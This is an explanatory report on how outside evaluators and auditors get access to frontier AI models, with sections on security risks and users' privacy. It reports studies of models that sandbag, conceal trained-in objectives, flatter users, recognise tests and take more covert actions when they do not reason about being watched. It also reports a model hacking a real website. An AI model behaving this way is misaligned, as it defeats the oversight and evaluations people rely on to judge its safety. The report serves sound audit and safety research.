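The EU's code of practice requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but leaves open what that means. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues tried to define it in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They divide access into three separate things a developer can grant: use of the model, information about it, and time. They then combine these into three levels.

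- **Access Level 1** gives black-box access and fairly basic information. Evaluators can query the model, its unfinished checkpoints and versions without refusals, read the raw chain of thought and switch safety filters off. They learn the standing instructions the model works under, which dangerous topics its training data covered and what safeguards it has. They get at least 20 business days.
- **Access Level 2** adds grey-box access. Evaluators can fine-tune the model on their own examples, see the probability it gave to each word and read the scores its safety filters assign. The developer also explains in detail how it ran its own tests. The minimum is again 20 business days.
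- **Access Level 3** adds white-box access. Evaluators see all the activations, and the gradients, which are the signals that training uses to adjust the weights. They also get a detailed breakdown of the training data and the developer's full internal test reports, and more than 20 business days to use it all.

Charnock and colleagues would use the first level for minor updates and low-risk models, the second for a significant jump in ability, and the third when the decision to release depends on the result. They match the levels to three standards in the code: "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is their own reading, and the AI Office could read the code differently.

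Even Level 1 gives evaluators more access than the term "black-box" suggests, since it includes a version of the model without refusals, which ordinary customers don't get. It is also more than evaluators were used to. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and Charnock and colleagues think that anything under about three weeks leaves too little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A developer that provides a thousand pages of documents but allows only five days has given evaluators very little. Charnock and colleagues thought frontier developers could clearly provide Level 2, but knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

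### Four levels of confidence in a company

In the same month, Brundage and colleagues published their own scheme of four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how far a reader can rely on an auditor's conclusion.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor works from | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, and largely the company's word | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed systems |
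| 2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, unredacted safety documents, interviews across the company | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, broken promises in the areas sampled | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
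| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams, unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the third and fourth. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they thought the third might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, if serious investment began soon. The fourth is meant for cases such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat.

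An access level describes what a developer provides so that someone can test a model, while an assurance level describes how much a reader can conclude about the company. Assurance depends on access, but also on how long the audit lasted, what else the auditor checked and who paid. The third assurance level, for example, requires funding from someone other than the audited company, so an audit that the developer pays for cannot reach that level, however much access the auditor has.

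An evaluator could therefore have Access Level 3 to a developer's flagship product, evaluate it well, and still miss a more dangerous model that only staff use. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake portfolio blindness. They list three others in which a sound finding about one part misleads people about the whole. The company may change the model's settings after the audit, components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, or the public product may be well protected while the weights behind it are not.

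The schemes also differ in which items each level includes. The first assurance level includes the model's raw scores for each possible next word, which Charnock and colleagues reserve for Access Level 2. A contract should therefore list the items the evaluator will get, because promising only "Level 1 access" could lead to a dispute.

Apollo Research's pilot audit at OpenAI shows that real arrangements can be hard to grade. Its four months are long enough for the second assurance level, but the team works under what Apollo Research calls "scoped rules of access". The audit's assurance level will depend on what those rules exclude.

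### Measuring what each resource buys

Both schemes rely on expert judgement about which access helps. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure this by giving simulated auditors different amounts of access, data and computing power and recording how well each one did.

The simulated auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and those between the input and output are called hidden layers. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. The next level added the numerical scores behind the answer, and each further level added one of the model's hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. Data was measured by the number of queries or transcripts the probe received, and computing power by the size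 of the probe. Every combination of access, data and computing power was run 64 times with different random choices.

They then looked for combinations of access and data with equal scores. If a probe with little access and plenty of data does as well as one with deep access and little data, an auditor could accept one in place of the other.

#### The two measures

For the first task, the score was the mean absolute error, or MAE. The auditor estimates a quantity for each of *m* models, and the MAE is the average distance between estimate and truth:

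MAE = (|estimate₁ − truth₁| + … + |estimateₘ − truthₘ|) / *m*

If the true values for two models are 0.10 and 0.30 and the auditor estimates 0.14 and 0.28, the errors are 0.04 and 0.02, and the mean absolute error (MAE) is 0.03. A lower MAE means the estimates are closer to the true values on average.

The other two tasks used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If the probe gives every reply a suspicion score, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. Tossing a coin would give 0.50, and a probe that always ranked lies above honest replies would reach 1.00. AUROC doesn't involve choosing a cut-off, so even with an AUROC of 0.98, an auditor wouldn't know how many honest replies the probe would wrongly flag.

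#### Task one: estimating unfairness

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers to sort cases into two classes. The probe had to estimate the difference between each model's average predictions for two groups, as an auditor might for men and women applying for loans.

More queries reduced the error most. For the larger probes, increasing the number of queries from 4 (the smallest set) to 100 (the largest) cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. A bigger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs can already estimate it.

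#### Task two: catching a dishonest developer

In the second task, the developer sometimes cheated by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a similar input, chosen because it produced the opposite answer. For example, an auditor might ask about one loan applicant and unknowingly receive the answer for another.

When the probe had only the model's yes or no answers, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of data or computing power, because a yes for one applicant looks the same as a yes for another. On average, access to the numerical score behind the answer added 0.08, and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer, which is closest to the input, added another 0.05. More queries raised the AUROC up to about 100 per model, while using a bigger probe rarely raised it.

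These gains raise the average only to about 0.69, which is far from reliable, though the average includes the smallest budgets. The simulated developer also made fairly little effort to deceive, since it passed on the true internal numbers for the substituted input. A more determined developer might forge those numbers too, although Goyal and colleagues point out that faking many layers consistently is harder than changing one answer.

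#### Task three: detecting lies

The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under an instruction to deceive. A wrong answer given under that instruction counted as a lie if the model otherwise answered the same question correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

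| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to a single hidden layer with 100 transcripts beat 3,000 transcripts with no hidden layers, so on average more data did not fully replace access. But nearly all the benefit came from that first layer, the one nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

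Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. With the reply text alone, the AUROC was 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so full access had much more room to improve the result on Mistral. Results on Mistral also kept improving with access to deeper layers, and extra data could make up for missing layers on that model. An access rule based on tests of one model could therefore be wrong for another.

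The probes did much worse on unfamiliar lies. With full access and all the data, their average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. In one of the new kinds, a model falsely denied knowing something when the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, a model chose a different answer because of such a purpose, and Llama's probe scored 0.49 and Mistral's 0.47, no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts of the familiar kind often lowered scores on unfamiliar lies, and for some lies so did more access. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned details of the training examples, perhaps including traces of the instruction to lie, rather than anything general about lying.

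This is the paper's most worrying result for an auditor, because a deceptive frontier model is unlikely to tell the kind of lie the auditor practised on. It also weakens the case for relying on access alone, since these probes had the most access to the model.

The experiments have other limits. In two of the three tasks, the models had only five inputs and were trained on artificial data. The probes learned from examples with known answers, which a real auditor often lacks. The experiments did not vary access to weights, training data, documents or interviews. Better methods might also get more out of the same access, so a layer that added nothing for these probes could still help someone else. The study is best used as guidance for negotiating access, and its numbers should not go into a regulation.

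### What an auditor can ask for when the developer refuses

Suppose a developer claims that its coding assistant never falsely tells customers it has tested their code. An auditor asks for the assistant's activations, and the developer refuses because they might reveal how the model works. The auditor can still ask for several other things.

1. It can ask for a smaller part of the same thing. In the lie-detection task, the layer nearest the output gave most of the benefit, and the probe saw only a summary of it, averaged over the reply and compressed to 256 numbers. The auditor could request 256 numbers per reply, which should reveal much less than the full activations.
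2. If that fails, it can ask for word probabilities and thousands of transcripts instead of hundreds. On the averages above, 3,000 transcripts would nearly make up for the missing layer. Someone has to establish which replies were lies, but here the computer's own records show whether the tests ran.
3. It should insist on variety. Three thousand false claims about one kind of test may teach it to catch only those. Mixing in false claims about other work, and keeping some kinds back to check the detector, would show whether it can handle a lie it hasn't seen.
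4. It can give up some computing power in exchange, since a much larger probe added little in this task.
5. It can rehearse on an open-weight model, where it can see everything, to find out how much accuracy it loses without the hidden layers. The answer might not carry over, as Mistral shows, but it is better than a guess.
6. It should report what the developer refused and narrow its conclusion to match.

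The last step gives the auditor some leverage. Brundage and colleagues argue that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards allow, and that disputes should go to arbitration. In this example, the auditor might write that it could not confirm the claim. If the developer expects its customers to read that statement, it has a reason to reconsider the 256 numbers.

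An auditor would negotiate differently over other claims. One checking for unfair treatment of two groups could give up access to activations and lose very little, provided it got enough queries to an unchanging version of the model. An auditor who suspects substituted answers should insist on at least the numerical scores, because with only yes-or-no outputs, no amount of data raised detection above chance. If it suspects that the developer has swapped the whole model, it could compare statistical signatures of the audited model and the public one, a check that Brundage and colleagues include in their second assurance level.

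Charnock and colleagues are more sceptical about such trades, writing that model access, information and time don't appear to be substitutes. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. An evaluator testing the model from outside may never find one, even with the full training data. But Charnock and colleagues accept that deeper access can partly make up for limited time, because an evaluator who sees word probabilities can learn from one query what would otherwise take many. Both positions can be reasonable, because more data can replace access only when the outputs contain the answer.

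### Auditing games with a known answer

Goyal's probes were built to detect a known target, but real auditors often don't know what to look for. Auditing games are closer to that situation, because one team trains a model with a secret problem and another team has to find it without being told what it is.

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and then trained it not to reveal this objective. Three of four teams found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes their success largely to samples of the training data, and notes that the team without the data failed. According to Goyal and colleagues, that team could also use the model only through an ordinary interface, so it lacked the weights as well. The experiment therefore can't show how much each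 kind of access contributed, and one failed team is very weak evidence. Still, the result suggests that evaluators should ask for training data as seriously as they do for activations, even though developers may guard the data just as closely.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a more discouraging result. Sandbagging means that a model hides what it can do. A team at AISI and its partners trained five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests. The team gave the three honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The auditors first had 160 working hours to question the models, read transcripts and examine activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and accusing all three honest ones.

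They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, which raised the score to two out of five, still worse than guessing. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test was enough to restore its full performance, but some honest models also improved, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A supervisor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be can still have evaluators train it before testing it, without ever finding out whether it was holding back. That requires fine-tuning access, which Charnock and colleagues place at Level 2.

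Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how often such methods work, because they used only ten models, including those in a practice round, and one team of auditors. They also note that the models they made to underperform did so unless given a password, and that a model underperforming in pursuit of its own goals might be easier or harder to catch.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent to avoid the problem of small samples. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 secret behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses.

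With an ordinary chat interface, the agent found the secret behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. The tools that looked inside the model did worse than this one, and a tool that tried to push the model towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the model began to admit to faults it didn't have. On the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then been trained most strongly not to confess it, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

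This result is consistent with the 2025 game if auditors there succeeded mainly because of the training data, which AuditBench never offered its agent. The agent was also a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which often failed to use the good evidence it had. A stronger agent or a human expert might get more from the internal tools. The best "black-box" method requires an interface that lets the auditor control the raw text the model continues. An ordinary chat window doesn't provide this, so an auditor should ask for it explicitly.

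### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same in a test as in real use, but many models can tell the two apart. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each family of closed models the newest did best. The study measured whether models can recognize a test when asked, which doesn't show that they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

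*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of the transcripts from one evaluation. Counts like this may be too low. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of another model, Mythos Preview, whose written reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 0.8% of cases and whose activations showed them in 6.5%. An evaluator who could read only the reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

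It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. In an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, the model o3 took covert actions in 13.2% of cases. When the researchers removed the passages in which it reasoned about being tested, the rate rose to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in a second comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) relays a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The effect probably varies between models, so an evaluator can't assume it is small for the one under test.

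A good test result means less when a dangerous model can recognise the test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that a safe model would pass the test 95% of the time. If a dangerous model wouldn't recognise the test and would pass 50% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 5.5%. If it would usually recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.5%, so the evaluator learns almost nothing.

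*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Better training doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *The Evaluation Differential* notes that training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the test.

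#### Whether deeper access solves the problem

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators need to see inside the model. It asks for access to raw chains of thought, activations, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. When Anthropic used steering on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to suppress the internal signs of recognising a test, some kinds of bad behaviour increased. An outside evaluator who can't use steering sees only the model's better behaviour. Apollo Research has a commercial interest in wider access, but Anthropic's use of steering on its own models is good evidence that this access is worth having.

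Internal evidence has weaknesses too. In the sandbagging game, a method that read activations pointed correctly to one of the cheating models, but the honest models' odd habits also triggered it. Seth and Sankarapu, who want regulators to use more internal evidence, accept that the methods aren't mature enough to settle claims about hidden objectives on their own. They propose a trial in which a developer supports a claim with three kinds of internal evidence and an outside verifier tries to reproduce each one. For detectors that read activations, they suggest a minimum AUROC of 0.95 on examples not used in training.

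Goyal's results show how such a threshold could mislead. A detector that scored 0.99 on new examples of a kind of lie it was trained on would pass easily, but it might score 0.67 on an unfamiliar kind. The threshold would be much more informative if the verifier tested the detector on kinds of deception that the developer had not trained it on.

### Writing the terms of access

The case against asking for ever more access is that the gains shrink. In the lie-detection task, access beyond one hidden layer added almost nothing, and on unfamiliar lies extra access sometimes made results worse. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title. An evaluator with full access still has to find something, understand it and show that it matters. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have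 too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions.

Although shrinking gains are an argument against blanket requests, they don't justify stopping at black-box access. The first steps beyond it were the most valuable in two of Goyal's three tasks, and most developers don't yet routinely grant them to outsiders. Each curve also covers only one question, so an evaluator with ten questions may need access to ten different things, each useless for the other nine questions.

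Apollo Research proposes a rule of parity. If a developer's own staff used some kind of access to test a model, outside evaluators should get the equivalent unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Regulators then don't have to predict which technique will matter next year, and it is harder for a developer to call a method too dangerous for outsiders while relying on it for its own safety claims. But a developer with poor internal testing would have to give outsiders very little access. A fixed minimum would solve that problem. Access Level 2 is a reasonable candidate because it includes fine-tuning, and the people who proposed it think existing safeguards can handle most of the security risk.

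Neither rule covers the company's own conduct. To check that, Charnock and colleagues recommended in September that embedded evaluators examine how the developer monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. They want this work done continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Checking monitoring and permissions depends on records that change daily, so an evaluator who receives a copy of the permission settings in January can't tell from it what the agents could access in March.

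## Protecting trade secrets, model weights and personal data

An evaluator who monitors a developer's permissions and logs from month to month also sees a lot of information the developer wants to keep secret. An attacker could copy the weights, and a competitor could learn how the developer trains its models or when it plans to release the next one. A criminal with an evaluator's login could use a version without safeguards, and strangers could read what users have told a chatbot about their health, marriage or debts. Losing a trade secret mostly harms the developer, but stolen weights and leaked conversations can harm people who had no say in the inspection.

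### The RUSI taskforce's map of the risks

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, set up a taskforce to work out what can go wrong. It held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff of frontier developers. Hurel and colleagues published the results in May 2026, with Google's support. Google has a stake in the subject, but the report argues against blanket restrictions on access, a position that a developer hoping to keep evaluators out would not favour.

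The report sorts the risks into seven categories.

1. Model theft: an attacker copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers (distillation).
2. Capability reconstruction: an attacker learns enough about the training methods and data to build a similar model.
3. Model manipulation: an attacker changes the model itself, for instance by planting a backdoor.
4. Safety bypass: an attacker gets round the safeguards without changing the model.
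5. Accidental exposure: somebody leaves sensitive material where others can find it.
6. Credential compromise: an attacker steals an evaluator's login.
7. Access persistence: a login still works after the evaluation has ended, and someone uses it.

The report's text describes seven kinds of access (its summary gives six): querying the model, reading its internals, changing its internals, seeing its configuration, seeing training and evaluation data, using the tools connected to it, and reaching the computers it runs on. A matrix rates how much each kind of access would help with each risk. A rating of "high" means the attack would be much harder without that access.

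Access to a model's internals carries a high risk of theft, because anyone who can read the weights may be able to copy them. Access to training data carries a high risk that someone will use it to reconstruct the model's capabilities. Ordinary querying carries only a medium risk of theft, because distillation (training another model on the outputs) takes a great many queries, but it carries a high risk that someone will find a way around the model's safeguards. Finding such bypasses is often the evaluator's job, so the danger is that the method leaks before the developer has fixed the flaw.

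Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. It includes fine-tuning, which evaluators need for recovering a model's hidden abilities. But an evaluator can fine-tune a separate copy on the developer's servers, so that the changes never reach the public model. The report recommends this kind of sandbox.

The ratings are expert judgements of how useful each kind of access would be to an attacker, not estimates of how often evaluators leak anything. Few of the report's examples involve evaluators. The closest example is from 2023, when Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model and the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. If the researchers had used the model on Meta's servers, they would have had no copy to leak.

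The report does not cover openly available models or access by regulators and law enforcement. Leaving out government access matters in Europe, where the AI Office can now demand a model's weights. A government office that held several companies' weights would be a bigger target than any private evaluator, and a developer unhappy with its security could not switch to another regulator.

### Safeguards and who supplies them

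Hurel and colleagues assign some safeguards to the developer alone and others to the developer and evaluator jointly. The table shows how they assign the main ones. The drawbacks in the last column are inferences from how evaluators work.

| Safeguard | Who supplies it | What it can cost the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| A workspace on the developer's systems that blocks exports | Developer | Evaluators can't repeat an analysis after they leave |
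| Logins that expire automatically | Developer | Access may end in the middle of a promising inquiry |
| Need-to-know approval for each item | Developer | The company under inspection decides what its inspector needs |
| Logging and review of evaluators' sessions | Both | The developer learns which tests the evaluators run |
| Security screening and training of staff | Both | Work starts later, and a small pool of evaluators shrinks |
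| Contract terms on destroying data and reporting breaches | Both | Nobody can re-examine destroyed evidence if a finding is disputed |

Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. The EU's rules let the Commission have a developer switch off logging that would reveal the Commission's tests, but without logs nobody could trace a leak. A third party could hold the logs instead and open them only after a suspected breach. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer forbid evaluators to take notes, but the developer could instead require them to work on its premises and keep their notes there, in a file that only they can open.

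Having evaluators work on the premises does little to protect ideas. An evaluator can't memorise billions of weights but can easily remember that a certain training method worked. Staff screening, confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before joining a competitor protect ideas better.

Safeguards should also let evaluators do their work. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough inquiry into an incident requires running the models involved, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff. A security rule that prevented any of these might be fine for a routine bias test but would seriously weaken an incident inquiry.

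#### Getting an answer without getting the data

Several technical methods let an evaluator test or query sensitive material without obtaining a copy. In one, the developer loads the weights into a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator can't normally read. The evaluator's test runs inside it, and only the results are released. This can protect both sides, because the evaluator never holds the weights and the developer doesn't need to see the test questions.

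A simpler method is to give the evaluator a connection limited to one kind of request, such as a request for a short summary of the model's activations. For company records, the evaluator could write a program that counts unread monitoring alerts, and the developer could run it and return the total.

All these methods require the evaluator to trust that the program ran on the right model and data. A developer could load a different model or leave out embarrassing logs, and the results would still look normal. The evaluator should therefore pick some records at random and read them in full on site to check that they match the totals.

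### Evaluators are targets too

Hurel and colleagues assign every technical safeguard, including secure logins, to the developer, and none to the evaluator alone. But evaluators keep transcripts and access keys on their own systems, and METR's experience in 2026 suggests that attackers know this.

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR. At the most restricted level, only researchers working directly on an unreleased model may know about it, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even in private. METR checks new employees' backgrounds and has them practise handling awkward questions. Its staff log in with phishing-resistant methods, mostly from approved devices, and security software monitors the logs for signs of an intruder. METR also warns about less obvious leaks, such as meeting titles on the screens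 outside conference rooms. Even saying that METR has no access to a certain model can reveal which models it can access.

METR had these measures and a security certification by February 2026. The first incident, which METR (2026) later disclosed, came in March. A researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page. AI had written most of the app, and a flaw in it silently turned the login off. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the code that lets software use a model. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 in credits on public models.

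METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use huge amounts of computing and produce strange errors. The developer had also donated the credits, so no bill arrived and the key had no spending limit. Free model access already raises questions about METR's independence, and in this case it also weakened security.

In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent deceptive messages to staff and used AI agents to search for weak points. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public transcript viewer. The database was supposed to contain only material from public models, but some sensitive model outputs had got into it. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The hackers had probed the same connection to the database, but METR found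 no evidence that they had discovered the flaw or read anything private.

METR concluded that no sensitive information was taken in either incident. In March, this was partly because it kept sensitive material separate from ordinary material. In May, that separation had already failed, and the outcome was partly luck. METR has since hired a security lead, moved its public services onto separate systems and added alerts for unusual spending. A developer would be right to ask an evaluator about such measures before giving it a key. METR is also easier to judge than an evaluator that reports no mistakes, because it has been open about its own.

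An evaluator's mistakes can also harm people outside the industry. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a hacking exercise run by Irregular, whose test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet but wasn't. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, which the model broke into. The RUSI report focuses on human attackers and human error, and treats model misbehaviour as a separate problem. Anyone who approves an evaluator's security should check both what can get into its test environment and what can get out.

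### What an evaluator may read of users' conversations

Users' conversations need separate rules because the secrets in them belong to neither the developer nor the evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum exempts customers' sensitive data from its demand for staff-level access. But some questions, such as whether a chatbot encourages delusions, are hard to answer without evidence from real use.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person. An evaluator may read such information if there is a legal basis and suitable safeguards, with further conditions for sensitive subjects such as health. The legal basis can be consent, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, also names legitimate interest and public interest. According to the EDPB's factsheet on scientific research (2026),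 companies may presume that research is compatible with the purpose for which they first collected the data. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that commercially funded work can qualify as scientific research, but pure market analysis can't. A study of chatbots and delusions would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether a routine check that a developer follows its own policies would.

Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft released for consultation in July, sets three tests for anonymity. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link the data to information about the same person elsewhere, or infer something specific about an individual. Data is safely anonymous if it passes all three tests and needs further analysis if it fails any of them.

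Whether data counts as personal can depend on who holds it. If a retailer hires an agency to analyse customer records, the records are personal data for both, because the retailer can identify the customers. If a hospital removes identifying details from records and sends them to an institute for the institute's own research, the EDPB would judge them from the institute's position, and they may be anonymous there. By analogy, an evaluator working to a developer's instructions would share the developer's legal position, while an independent one might not. The distinction makes little difference to raw conversations, since a user who mentions a name, an employer and an illness is identifiable to almost anyone. The developer must also still tell users who will receive their data. The EU's highest court has ruled, in a case the EDPB cites, that this duty applies if the data is personal when the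 company collects it, even if it will be anonymous for the recipient.

Consent is clearest when people know what they are agreeing to. For example, Anthropic runs interview studies in which it may share answers with outside researchers or journalists, subject to choices participants make during the session. Agreeing to let a company use one's conversations to improve its models is a much weaker basis for letting a stranger read them. Users also can't consent on behalf of other people they mention, such as a friend whose drinking they ask about.

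#### Sampling and removing names

Reading a small random sample of conversations exposes few people's personal data, but it can easily miss rare harms. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 1,000, an evaluator who reads 300 has a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of seeing no examples. The evaluator would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Removing names offers limited protection, because the remaining details can still identify someone. A conversation about a rare disease in a small town, for example, may point to one person. Removing enough detail to prevent this may also remove information the evaluator needs, such as the fact that the user was 14.

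#### Automated summaries

A third approach has an AI model read the conversations so that people don't have to. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) described such a system at Anthropic, which now calls it Anthropic Insights. For each conversation, Claude answers a set question, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar answers and drops groups that are too small. Claude then describes each remaining group, and the researcher sees only the descriptions and the numbers.

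In 2026 Anthropic let three outside teams design studies with this system, each on about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), no outsider saw a raw conversation. Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results. They identified no users, but they linked one group to a popular piece of open-source software.

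*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a stronger attacker, who can add conversations to the data before the system summarises it. The test used a local copy of the system, with 100 invented patients hidden among real public conversations. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the illness. With 1,000 conversations, the attack extracted the illness for 65% of patients when Qwen models ran the system and 17% when Claude models did. When it returned an illness, it was almost never wrong. The success rate fell as the data grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it fell from 26% at 1,000 conversations to 2% at 100,000. These figures leave out the system's final automated privacy check, which *CLIOPATRA* tested separately and found unreliable.

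Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. It doesn't publish the dates of a sample until afterwards, it draws the sample from a very large number of conversations, and its staff review every description. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that Anthropic's audit did not cover attackers who plant conversations. Anthropic is probably right that an attack on its pilot would have failed. But the Imperial team worked only from the published results, so we can learn little about this danger from its failure to identify anyone.

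Annamalai and colleagues would prefer a mathematical guarantee. The usual one is differential privacy, which limits how much any single conversation can affect what the system publishes:

P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

The number ε sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, including someone's conversation can make any given result at most about 10.5% more likely. Systems usually achieve this by adding random noise, which changes a simple count by about ten on average at ε = 0.1. An auditor could still measure a common behaviour accurately, but couldn't tell whether a dangerous one had occurred in ten conversations or none.

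Summaries can also be wrong, and Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. When asked what Claude did badly, Claude will find a fault even where there was none, and may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". The teams first tested their questions on public conversations, but some that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's users. Anthropic therefore warns against using the descriptions to estimate how common a harm is. The samples also excluded business customers, so they couldn't have revealed a problem specific to, say, a bank's chatbot.

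Evaluators can best use automated summaries to decide where to look. If the summaries suggest that a model encourages delusions, a few vetted people could read a small number of the relevant conversations on the developer's premises, with names removed and, where possible, with the users' consent. The evaluator could then determine whether the problem was real, and only dozens of conversations would be exposed rather than thousands.

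### When security is a reason to refuse

Developers can cite security for almost any refusal, and outsiders usually can't check whether the concern is sincere. Hurel and colleagues cite 2024 research which found that some large AI companies were fairly open while others gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. Companies with similar secrets should face similar risks, so security alone probably doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI also signed agreements with four embedded evaluators within about two months of Altman's pledge. That is little time to solve a serious security problem, which suggests that the obstacle had partly been unwillingness. A particular refusal may still be honest, since companies differ in how well they can isolate a visitor.

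The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", that access should protect training data and weights, and that assessors must show they can handle sensitive material before they get any. It adds that outsiders sometimes can't repeat a developer's tests because sharing the methods would reveal company secrets. The demand for good security seems reasonable after METR's two incidents. Hurel and colleagues also want evaluators to request only what a task requires. The disagreement is over who decides what is necessary, which the Forum leaves largely to the developer.

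When a developer refuses access, a supervisor can test whether the refusal is justified by asking which of the seven risks the developer fears and what safeguard would be enough. Suppose a developer won't let an evaluator read its monitoring logs. If it fears that copies will leak, the evaluator can offer to read them on the developer's machines. If the logs contain customers' data, software can mask most of it. A developer that still refuses, while its own contractors read the same logs, probably has a reason other than security. A refusal to explain a new training method is easier to justify, because the evaluator could remember the method after leaving.

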